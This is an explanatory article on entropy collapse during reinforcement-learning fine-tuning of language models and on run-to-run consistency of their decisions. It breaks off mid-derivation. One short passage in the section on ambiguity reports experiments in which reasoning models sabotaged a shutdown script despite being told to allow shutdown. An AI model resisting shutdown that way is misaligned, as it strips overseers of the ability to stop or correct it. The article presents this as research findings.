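# Entropy collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and the run-to-run consistency of language-model decisions

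## What does it mean for a model to disagree with itself, and how is that measured?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time and picks each piece partly at random. Two answers to the same question may therefore differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance. The difference matters more now that companies connect these models to tools and let them act. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for managers and researchers, give the example of a customer-support agent. Faced with one and the same message, the agent may ask a clarifying question on one run, look up the account on another, and on another hand the case to a human. (A run is one complete sample from a model on a fixed prompt or task, with any reasoning and tool use included.)

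After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people like or that a program can confirm. This later training tends to concentrate the model's output on fewer possibilities. Entropy collapse occurs when the model's uncertainty about its next piece of text falls to a very low level during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good outputs. One might expect a model in that state to reach the same decision every time, but whether it does is a separate question from whether the decisions it repeats are right.

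### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then uses pseudo-random numbers to draw one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. One unlikely draw early on can therefore change everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term "policy" for the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt.

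A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. The decoder divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, a method that *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces to work from 1985. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes an equivalent method, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 change to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the top token, but *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) still found that 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed between two identical runs.

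### From base model to reasoning model

A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of text drawn mostly from the web. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, writes two sentences about Bush and stops.

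Preference tuning trains the model on judgements, by people or by another model, of which output is better. In the classic method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Lambert points out that each judgement applies to a whole response rather than to individual tokens, and that much of what changes at this stage is style.

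Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks whether the answer is right, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Lambert and co-workers coined the name in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of 16 answers to each question at temperature 1 and gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward counts only correctness and 12 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the right answers more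 probable and the wrong ones less. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. R1-Zero, the version trained without any human examples of reasoning, improved its average success rate on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several of its runs raised the score to 86.7%, which shows that the runs still disagreed, because voting among identical answers would not have changed the score.

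### Tokens, traces and decisions

Runs of the same model can differ in their tokens, reasoning traces, and decisions. Tokens vary from draw to draw. A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and two traces may follow different reasoning or express the same reasoning in different words. A decision is the conclusion a run reaches. People who rely on the model mostly care about decisions, but researchers usually plot a token-level quantity during training.

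That quantity is token entropy. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, give the exact definition: at each generated position, take

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

over the whole vocabulary, then average over positions and prompts. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is the natural one. Answer entropy applies the same formula to final answers, after grouping many runs on one prompt by what they conclude. Rath and colleagues count an answer that their software cannot read as a category of its own. Otherwise a model whose formatting had broken down could pass for one that had settled on an answer.

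The two entropies are connected. The uncertainty in a trace and its answer together is the same whichever of the two one counts first, so for a fixed prompt

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{trace}) + H(\text{answer}\mid\text{trace}) - H(\text{trace}\mid\text{answer}).$$

H(trace) is the sum of the next-token uncertainties, so it equals average token entropy times average length. H(answer | trace) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the trace is written, and it is usually small because most traces end by stating a conclusion. H(trace | answer) is the variety of routes and wordings that lead to the same conclusion, and it is by far the largest correction. A trace of 5,000 tokens at 0.05 nats per token carries 250 nats of uncertainty, while a yes-or-no decision can carry at most 0.69, so nearly all the uncertainty in such a trace is about how the model reaches its answer.

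This is why token entropy can fall while decisions still vary. Suppose a model has narrowed to two fixed scripts of 1,000 tokens, one ending in yes and one in no, with an even chance of either at the first token. Its token entropy averages 0.0007 nats, which is almost zero, but it is still equally likely to answer yes or no. Training has removed the variety within each conclusion without affecting the choice between them. Conversely, token entropy rises while the decision stays the same when a model learns many different ways to solve a problem that all arrive at the same number.

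Token entropy and answer entropy often move together in practice. When Rath and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with GRPO, token entropy fell by 0.055 nats and answer entropy by 0.164. Both fell in each of three training seeds. Both rose when they trained the model to imitate its own shortest correct solutions. The direction of GRPO's effect is disputed, however. Rath and colleagues note that another group found GRPO raised token entropy in two larger models that had already learned to reason from a stronger model.

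### Measures of disagreement

A model disagrees with itself when runs on the same prompt reach different answers, and measuring this doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If each run ends in answer *a* with probability p_a, self-disagreement is the probability that two independent runs reach different answers, or 1 − Σ p_a². One measure in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) is the flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the most common answer. *LUMOS* (2026) reports the complement, the share of 11 predictions that match the most common option on a multiple-choice question.

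When a task has a right outcome, each run can be counted as a success or a failure. If the success rate is p, the outcome variance is p(1 − p), and the self-disagreement between success and failure is twice that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the outcome consistency of agents as 1 minus the variance divided by its maximum of 0.25, which equals (2p − 1)².

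Two further measures cover k runs together. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k. It suits programming, where tests can identify an attempt that works. A customer-service agent can't make several attempts and keep the best one, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for that setting in *τ-bench*. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, p^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on an agent's performance under repetition and pass^k as a lower bound. A model's inconsistency gap is the difference between what it can do on some runs and what it does on every run.

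A task with a success rate of 0.8 shows how far apart these numbers lie:

| Success rate p | Outcome variance | Self-disagreement (success or failure) | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.81 | above 0.9999 | 0.77 |

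At a success rate of 0.8, five attempts almost surely include at least one success, but all five succeed only about one time in three. The rows for 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, self-disagreement and consistency, although the first model is mostly wrong and the second is mostly right. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that always fails is perfectly consistent.

Sorting answers into success and failure also hides how much the wrong answers vary. At p = 0.8, self-disagreement over answers is 0.32 if the 20% of runs that fail all give the same wrong answer, as in the table, but it approaches 0.36 if each gives a different one.

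These quantities are easy to overestimate from a few runs. With c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Eight successes in ten runs give 56/252, or 0.22, for pass^5. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, and this method overestimates pass^5 on average. The consistency score can also be too high. With five runs per task, a task with two equally likely outcomes scores 0.2 on average when it should score 0.

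An average success rate over many tasks does not show how consistent a model is on each one. A rate of 0.8 could mean that every task succeeds four times in five, which makes pass^5 0.33, or that four tasks in five always succeed and the rest never do, which makes it 0.8. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts, and its pass^20 was 47.53%. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance, pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so the model must have been close to certain to succeed on nearly half the tasks. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts, but its successes were much less concentrated in particular tasks. It succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks (pass@20) and all 20 times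 on only 10.93% (pass^20).

Pass@k and pass^k depend only on p, so they don't measure how a model's answers vary beyond the split into right and wrong. In the experiment by Rath and colleagues, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers per problem by 1.30 on average over training, while the imitation method raised it by 0.56. Yet their pass@8 scores were 0.914 and 0.910, too close to tell apart. When the researchers looked at the wrong answers alone, they found that much of the difference in distinct answers came from GRPO making fewer errors. But correct solutions were also about 15% less varied after GRPO.

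Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than from consistently wrong answers. So it can rise even as runs disagree less, if the consistent errors shrink faster.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports benchmark scores with standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points over five repetitions of a whole question set, and warns against mistaking that stability for correctness. A stable total also doesn't guarantee stable decisions, because flips in opposite directions cancel. On 1,000 questions with a success rate of 0.8 each, the total would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, while about 320 questions would change between success and failure from one run to the next.

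### When variety is not a fault

Even a perfectly coherent agent can give different answers to the same question. Graham and colleagues give two reasons for this. The question may be ambiguous, so different runs interpret it in different reasonable ways, or the model may be roughly indifferent between the options.

Graham and colleagues take their example of ambiguity from work on shutdown. Researchers gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down, but the models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda later made the prompt state that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance largely disappeared. For indifference, Graham and colleagues point to experiments that force a model to choose which nation's citizens to save. The model picks one country with some probability,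 which looks like a weak preference, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

To rule out both explanations as far as they could, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that are either high-stakes or have a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question, used a second model to sort the responses into mutually incompatible positions, and calculated the entropy over those groups. A model that always says it has no preference counts as holding one position. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats, equivalent to about 1.06 positions per question. This is very little disagreement, but they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions and do not treat a low score as proof of coherence. They also had no independent check that each question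 was unambiguous. Everyday requests are rarely this clear-cut, so 0.06 nats is probably closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

Disagreement between runs can do harm even when the model is not at fault. Two customers with identical claims may receive different refunds because the policy is ambiguous, and the result is as unequal as if the model were erratic. In other work, variety is the goal. Someone who asks for a slogan ten times hopes for ten different slogans, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that repeating the same steps may be undesirable in open-ended creative tasks.

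### Runs, rephrasings and retrained copies

Disagreement between runs is easy to confuse with other kinds of instability, so the strict test is to hold everything fixed and sample again. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer-feedback analysis, keeps the prompt, documents, provider settings and software path constant, so that only the run varies. Holding everything fixed is harder with agents. A database may change between runs, and in τ-bench a language model plays the customer, so part of the measured variation comes from differences in what the customer says.

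Rephrasing a question tests whether the decision survives a change that should not matter. Graham and colleagues separated this effect from run-to-run variation using 20 questions, mostly factual, each in three framings, such as neutral, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. They sampled 20 responses per framing and split the total answer entropy into the average spread within a framing and the extra spread that appears when the framings are pooled. Wherever a model's answers varied much, the spread within a framing was several times larger than the extra spread from pooling, so most of the inconsistency would have occurred under a single wording. A model could also show the reverse pattern, giving the same answer every time it sees one phrasing but a different answer to each phrasing.

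Separately trained copies of a model can also disagree with each other. Training involves chance, both in the order of the examples and in the outputs the model samples, so two copies trained by the same recipe from the same starting point end up as different policies. Rath and colleagues trained three copies per method and accounted for the variation between them in their statistics, rather than treating the copies as repeats of one measurement. Each copy might answer with perfect consistency and still contradict the other two, which resampling from any one copy would not reveal.

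## Why does reinforcement learning narrow a model's output distribution?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In a pretrained model, most of these outputs are already likely, so most updates make likely outputs even likelier. This narrows the distribution, even though the usual training objective contains no entropy term. Updates that make a rare output more probable widen the distribution. Which effect is larger depends partly on training details, such as the number of updates on each batch of samples.

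### The covariance rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for the effect of a single update. To a first approximation, the entropy at a given point in the text changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

Here π(a) is the probability of option a under the current policy, A(a) is its advantage, and η is the learning rate. The covariance weights each option by its probability. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that likely options tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and rises when it is negative.

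Take a prompt with two possible answers, X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3, and suppose only X earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.7, so X has an advantage of +0.3 and Y of −0.7. Their log-probabilities are −0.357 and −1.204. Because the average advantage is zero, the covariance is the average of the products:

0.7 × (−0.357) × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−1.204) × (−0.7) = +0.178

With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.0178 nats. In the exact calculation, the probability of X rises from 0.7 to 0.721 and entropy falls by 0.018 nats, from 0.611 to 0.592. If only Y earns the reward instead, the covariance is −0.178, the probability of X falls to 0.679, and entropy rises to 0.628.

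That rise is temporary if Y keeps earning the reward. Entropy peaks at 0.693 nats when the two answers are equally likely and the covariance is zero. After that, Y is the more likely answer, and each further reward lowers entropy. So a reward that always favours the same answer eventually narrows the distribution, wherever it starts. The fall slows near the end, and the covariance is only 0.045 once the rewarded answer has a probability of 0.99.

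This form of the rule applies to the natural policy gradient, which adds η times the advantage to each option's score before softmax. The ordinary policy gradient first multiplies the advantage by the option's probability, so the rule uses the covariance between log π and πA instead. In the example, this covariance is smaller, at 0.075, but has the same sign.

To check the rule, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and treated each whole response as one option. The covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was large early, when entropy was falling fast, and settled at a lower level as entropy fell more slowly. It was also larger on easy prompts, where the model's likely answers are usually right.

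In a stricter test, reported in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under five settings and found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. They suspect the optimiser is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers normally use AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding, since two curves can follow the same trend over the whole of training while their short-term fluctuations are unrelated. The rule seems to explain why entropy usually falls, but it doesn't reliably predict the change at any single step.

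### The entropy–reward law

Cui and colleagues also looked at how entropy and accuracy move together. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, and took no measures to preserve entropy. Every model lost most of its entropy early. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A curve with two fitted constants described the relation:

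$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is accuracy on held-out problems and H is token entropy. The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but vary little across the three reinforcement-learning algorithms tested. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code.

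At zero entropy the formula gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the model's ceiling. With made-up constants a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 0.27 at an entropy of 0.5 nats and cannot exceed 0.40. A model with exactly zero token entropy would write the same text on every run, so its self-disagreement would be zero, and it would answer the same 40% of questions correctly and the same 60% wrongly every time.

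Why the relation should take this shape is less clear. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate law of the same form, but only for a particular, exponentially shrinking learning rate and a fully trained model that earns the maximum reward on average. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, offer a simpler partial explanation. They split the entropy of whole responses by correctness:

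$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

Here ρ is the success rate, H⁺ is the entropy among correct responses and H⁻ is the entropy among wrong ones. The term h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether a response is right, which is at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If H⁺ is 100 nats and H⁻ is 300, raising the success rate from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the total from about 260 nats to about 140, even though the correct solutions are as varied as before. Some of the entropy is therefore lost just because the model makes fewer mistakes. Huang and colleagues add that this shift can't explain why other researchers saw pass@k fall, so training must also narrow the correct responses, as Rath and colleagues found.

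Cui and colleagues doubt that their law is universal, because research groups that started from different models or trained on samples from other models saw different entropy patterns.

### Can accuracy rise without a fall in entropy?

The law describes training without intervention. Jin and colleagues tested an intervention on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had a token entropy of 0.366 nats before training. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below that level and grew stronger until it recovered. Entropy dropped at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, still kept rising and finished above that of the model trained without the bonus.

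The table gives the results for this and several other settings. Accuracy is the average success rate over 64 runs per question, and both scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the model received four updates per batch of samples, and both clipping thresholds (explained in the next part) were 0.2.

| Setting (Jin and colleagues) | Token entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | pass@64 (%) |
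|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Upper clipping threshold 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower clipping threshold 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower clipping threshold 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
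| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Final entropy varied by a factor of 60 across the trained models, while accuracy stayed between 42% and 45%. Keeping entropy high gained only 0.4 points over plain GRPO, and the gain did not carry over to other subjects. On a coding benchmark outside the training data's coverage, plain GRPO reached 12.4% and the model with the bonus 6.3%. The experiment shows that a model can more than double its accuracy without losing its entropy, but it does not show that keeping entropy high makes a better model.

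The row for plain GRPO also shows that a model can remain inconsistent after its entropy collapses. Entropy had fallen to 0.018 nats per token by the end of training, yet pass@64 was 26 points higher than accuracy. The model must therefore have given both right and wrong answers to at least 26% of the questions within the same 64 runs.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, also suggests that entropy is an unreliable guide to accuracy. The GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 benchmark problems. DAPO scored highest on that benchmark, at 77.2%, but no ranking of the methods held across both model sizes and all metrics.

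### Positive advantages and clipping

Jin and colleagues trace most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. When an update raises the probability of a sampled token, softmax lowers the probability of all the other tokens. The sampled token is usually already likely, so the distribution becomes more concentrated. A negative advantage lowers the sampled token's probability and raises that of the alternatives. The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Training only on the successes ended with an entropy of 0.015 nats, and training only on the failures ended with 0.884 nats. Both models were less accurate than the one trained on all its tokens.

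Clipping changes the balance between these two effects. GRPO collects a batch of responses and updates the model several times on parts of that batch. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips this ratio to keep the model close to the version that generated the responses. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε_high and ε_low are commonly 0.2.

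The upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. At ε_high = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops contributing to the update when it reaches 1.2%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the limit never applies to it. Clipping therefore holds back successful but unlikely tokens, whose reinforcement would raise entropy under the covariance rule, while likely tokens can keep growing. The DAPO method introduced a change called clip-higher, which raises ε_high to 0.28 and gives rare tokens more room to grow. If a token grew to the limit in each of ten batches, its probability would rise about 6-fold at the old threshold and about 12-fold at the new one. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, this change alone pushed entropy above its starting level.

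The lower limit, by contrast, stops training from pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens with negative advantages all the way to zero. Loosening it to 0.28 therefore made the collapse slightly worse, and tightening it to 0.12 left more entropy.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the effects of clipping by assuming random rewards. Because these rewards are unrelated to the response, they don't raise or lower entropy on average, so any remaining drift comes from clipping. They prove that clipping positive-advantage updates lowers entropy and clipping negative-advantage updates raises it. The proof requires conditions that hold when a few tokens have most of the probability, as in pretrained language models, and it covers simplified update rules rather than AdamW.

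However, clipping is not the root cause of entropy collapse. Entropy still fell from 0.366 to 0.118 nats in an experiment with a single update per batch, where clipping cannot occur because the new and old probabilities are identical when the algorithm computes their ratio.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the two thresholds and found that average mathematics performance was best when entropy stayed within a stable range, and worse when it collapsed or grew without limit. A policy that is too random rarely samples a line of reasoning good enough to learn from.

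### Reused samples and narrow data

Updating several times on the same batch amplifies whatever entropy trend is already there. After the first update, the remaining samples in the batch come from an older version of the model, which makes the later updates off-policy. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch at the default clipping thresholds and measured final entropies of 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 nats. When they set ε_high to 0.28, entropy rose instead, and it rose faster with more updates. Under the default thresholds, going from one update to four increased accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by less than a point and lowered pass@64 by about three points.

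Less varied training data also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped their roughly 17,000 training problems into 1,000 clusters of similar problems and built training sets of five smaller sizes from the largest clusters. They compared these with random sets of the same sizes, which should be more varied. The clustered sets left the model with less entropy at four of the five sizes. Training on 616 clustered problems gave a final entropy of 0.024 nats, compared with 0.118 for the full set, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.1% compared with 44.1%. A random set of 616 problems gave an accuracy of only 41.2%, so accuracy varies a good deal between small training sets.

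### Narrowing through chance alone

Even updates with no preferred direction can narrow a distribution. Suppose one of two answers has a probability of 0.7, and a random update moves it to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chance. Its average probability stays at 0.7, but the average entropy falls from 0.611 nats to 0.587, because the entropy is 0.673 at 0.6 and 0.500 at 0.8. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random changes that leave the average probabilities the same lower it on average.

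Huang and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that entropy collapse comes partly from sampling noise that builds up across updates, which they call variance accumulation. Each update is computed from a limited number of samples, so it contains some error. In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, the target stays the same and later updates can correct the error. In reinforcement learning, the model draws its next samples from the distribution that the noisy update has already changed, so the errors accumulate. An output that becomes rare by chance appears in fewer later samples and has fewer chances to become common again, much as a gene variant can disappear from a small population without any selection against it.

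They tested the idea by training a model on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every response, so the reward carried no information. They proved that expected entropy falls at each step, as long as entropy is concave along the path of the update. They then gave every response a reward of −1. The theorem still predicts that entropy falls on average, through rare and unusually large drops, even though likely responses now receive the most punishment, which would seem to raise entropy. These drops appeared in the experiment. The result doesn't contradict the high entropy that Jin and colleagues got from negative advantages, because Jin and colleagues penalised only failures, which gave the updates a consistent direction.

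It is still unclear how much of the entropy collapse in ordinary reinforcement learning comes from noise. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, methods that reduce the noise by subtracting an average reward slowed the loss of entropy and reached about the same reward on the training set.

### Attempts to control entropy

The traditional remedy for entropy collapse in reinforcement learning is to add a bonus for high entropy to the objective. Cui and colleagues found this bonus hard to tune for language models. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over other methods. A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

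The researchers then targeted the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, tokens contributed 0.003 on average, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. One method, Clip-Cov, excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from each update, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens. Another, KL-Cov, keeps such tokens but penalises large changes to their probabilities. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did after GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Compared with GRPO, KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

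Jin and colleagues did not reproduce the accuracy gain on their own model. Clip-Cov raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.209 nats and pass@64 from 71.3% to 75.8%, but accuracy stayed at 45.0%. Excluding the same share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, gave almost the same accuracy (44.9%) but much lower entropy. The benefit of choosing tokens by covariance therefore seems to be more varied output, at least for this model.

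Clip-Cov can also fail outright. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped giving answers in the required format. Once nearly every response failed, rewards no longer differed within a group, which left the model little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, likewise concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not always prevent it. In an experiment without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, so high entropy did not guarantee useful exploration.

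### Confidence in wrong answers

A narrower distribution gives higher probabilities to whatever the model writes, including its mistakes. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the difference between them was smaller. The model had become more confident, but its confidence was less useful for telling correct responses from incorrect ones, a fault known as miscalibration.

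The overconfidence and the loss of separation both got worse when the researchers added a term that pushed entropy down, and a term that pushed entropy up reduced both. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern after GRPO training. A confident answer is therefore weaker evidence of a correct one after training than before.

### Entropy cycles in agent training

Most of these results come from tasks where the model writes a single response. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports a different pattern in agents trained to act over many turns in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Entropy fell at first, then shot up, subsided, and shot up again.

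An agent must write its tool calls in an exact format that it barely learned in pretraining. Early reinforcement learning mostly corrects formatting errors, so the share of valid actions rises steeply. Entropy initially falls because probability concentrates on a small set of well-formed runs.

Those runs then resemble one another so closely that training can't easily reward one and penalise another. Li, Im and Li averaged the model's internal representations over each run and found that successful and failed runs overlapped heavily, more so than in other language-model tasks. A run's gradient is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that run more probable. Runs with similar representations tend to have similar gradients, so making one less probable also makes the other less probable. The researchers call this gradient interference.

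An update can make a successful run less probable. Suppose the log-probability gradient of a successful run has a squared length of 4, that of a failed run has a squared length of 9, and their inner product is 5. With advantages of +1 and −1, the update follows the first gradient minus the second. The successful run's log-probability then changes in proportion to 4 − 5 = −1, and the failed run's in proportion to 5 − 9 = −4, so both runs become less probable.

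The lost probability goes to other outputs. Valid runs are the most likely ones by this stage, so the updates lower the probability of the most likely outputs and entropy rises, as the covariance rule predicts when the covariance is negative. The flatter distribution produces more varied runs, which interfere less with one another. Successful runs then regain probability, the policy concentrates on them, the runs become similar again, and entropy starts to rise again.

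The researchers sampled 1,024 runs at various points in training and counted two kinds of degenerate output: sentences repeated within a response, and product attributes that did not appear on the web page. Both became more common while entropy was high, and they often persisted, and sometimes increased, after it fell. An agent that repeats itself but still buys the right product earns the reward, so training reinforces the repetition along with the purchase. Two agents with equally low entropy can therefore differ in quality, depending on which habits they picked up during earlier peaks.

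In the worst case, a rise in entropy ended learning, and Llama-3.2-1B finished GRPO training on WebShop with a success rate of 0%. Li, Im and Li added a small classifier that trains the model to represent successful and failed runs differently, which should reduce the interference. Llama-3.2-1B then reached 79.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which had not collapsed, the classifier raised success from 77.0% to 80.1% on WebShop and from 81.0% to 83.8% on AlfWorld.

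## When does a narrower distribution make decisions more repeatable?

Rewarding right answers shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones. If a model was already right most of the time, its runs then agree more often. If it was nearly always wrong, it starts to succeed on some runs and fail on others, so its results become harder to predict even as accuracy improves. A formula for the ideal result of training gives the boundary between these cases, but the calculations based on it are derivations, not measurements of real models.

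### The odds of success

Many training recipes maximise the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a model that could represent any distribution, the best solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability of output y before training, and r(y) is its reward. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

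Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what happens when a right output earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The formula multiplies the weight of every right output by m = exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of m, and the new success rate is

$$p' = \frac{mp}{1-p+mp}$$

With β = 0.455, for example, m is 9, and a success rate of 50% rises to 90%. Raising a success rate from 10% to 90% requires m = 81, or a β of 0.23.

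In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) consider the formula a reasonable model even for recipes without a KL penalty, because training begins at the base model and usually stops well before it converges. The natural policy gradient follows the formula exactly without a penalty. Each of its updates multiplies the odds of success by exp(η), where η is the learning rate, so 22 updates at η = 0.1 give m ≈ 9.

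In GRPO, the effective m varies with the current success rate because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success rate converges to a value above the reference model's. GRPO therefore also raises the success rate, but by a different amount.

### Why hard tasks can become less predictable

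Substituting the new success rate into the outcome variance gives

$$p'(1-p') = \frac{m\,p(1-p)}{(1-p+mp)^2}$$

This is larger than the original p(1 − p) when (1 − p + mp)² is less than m, which simplifies to

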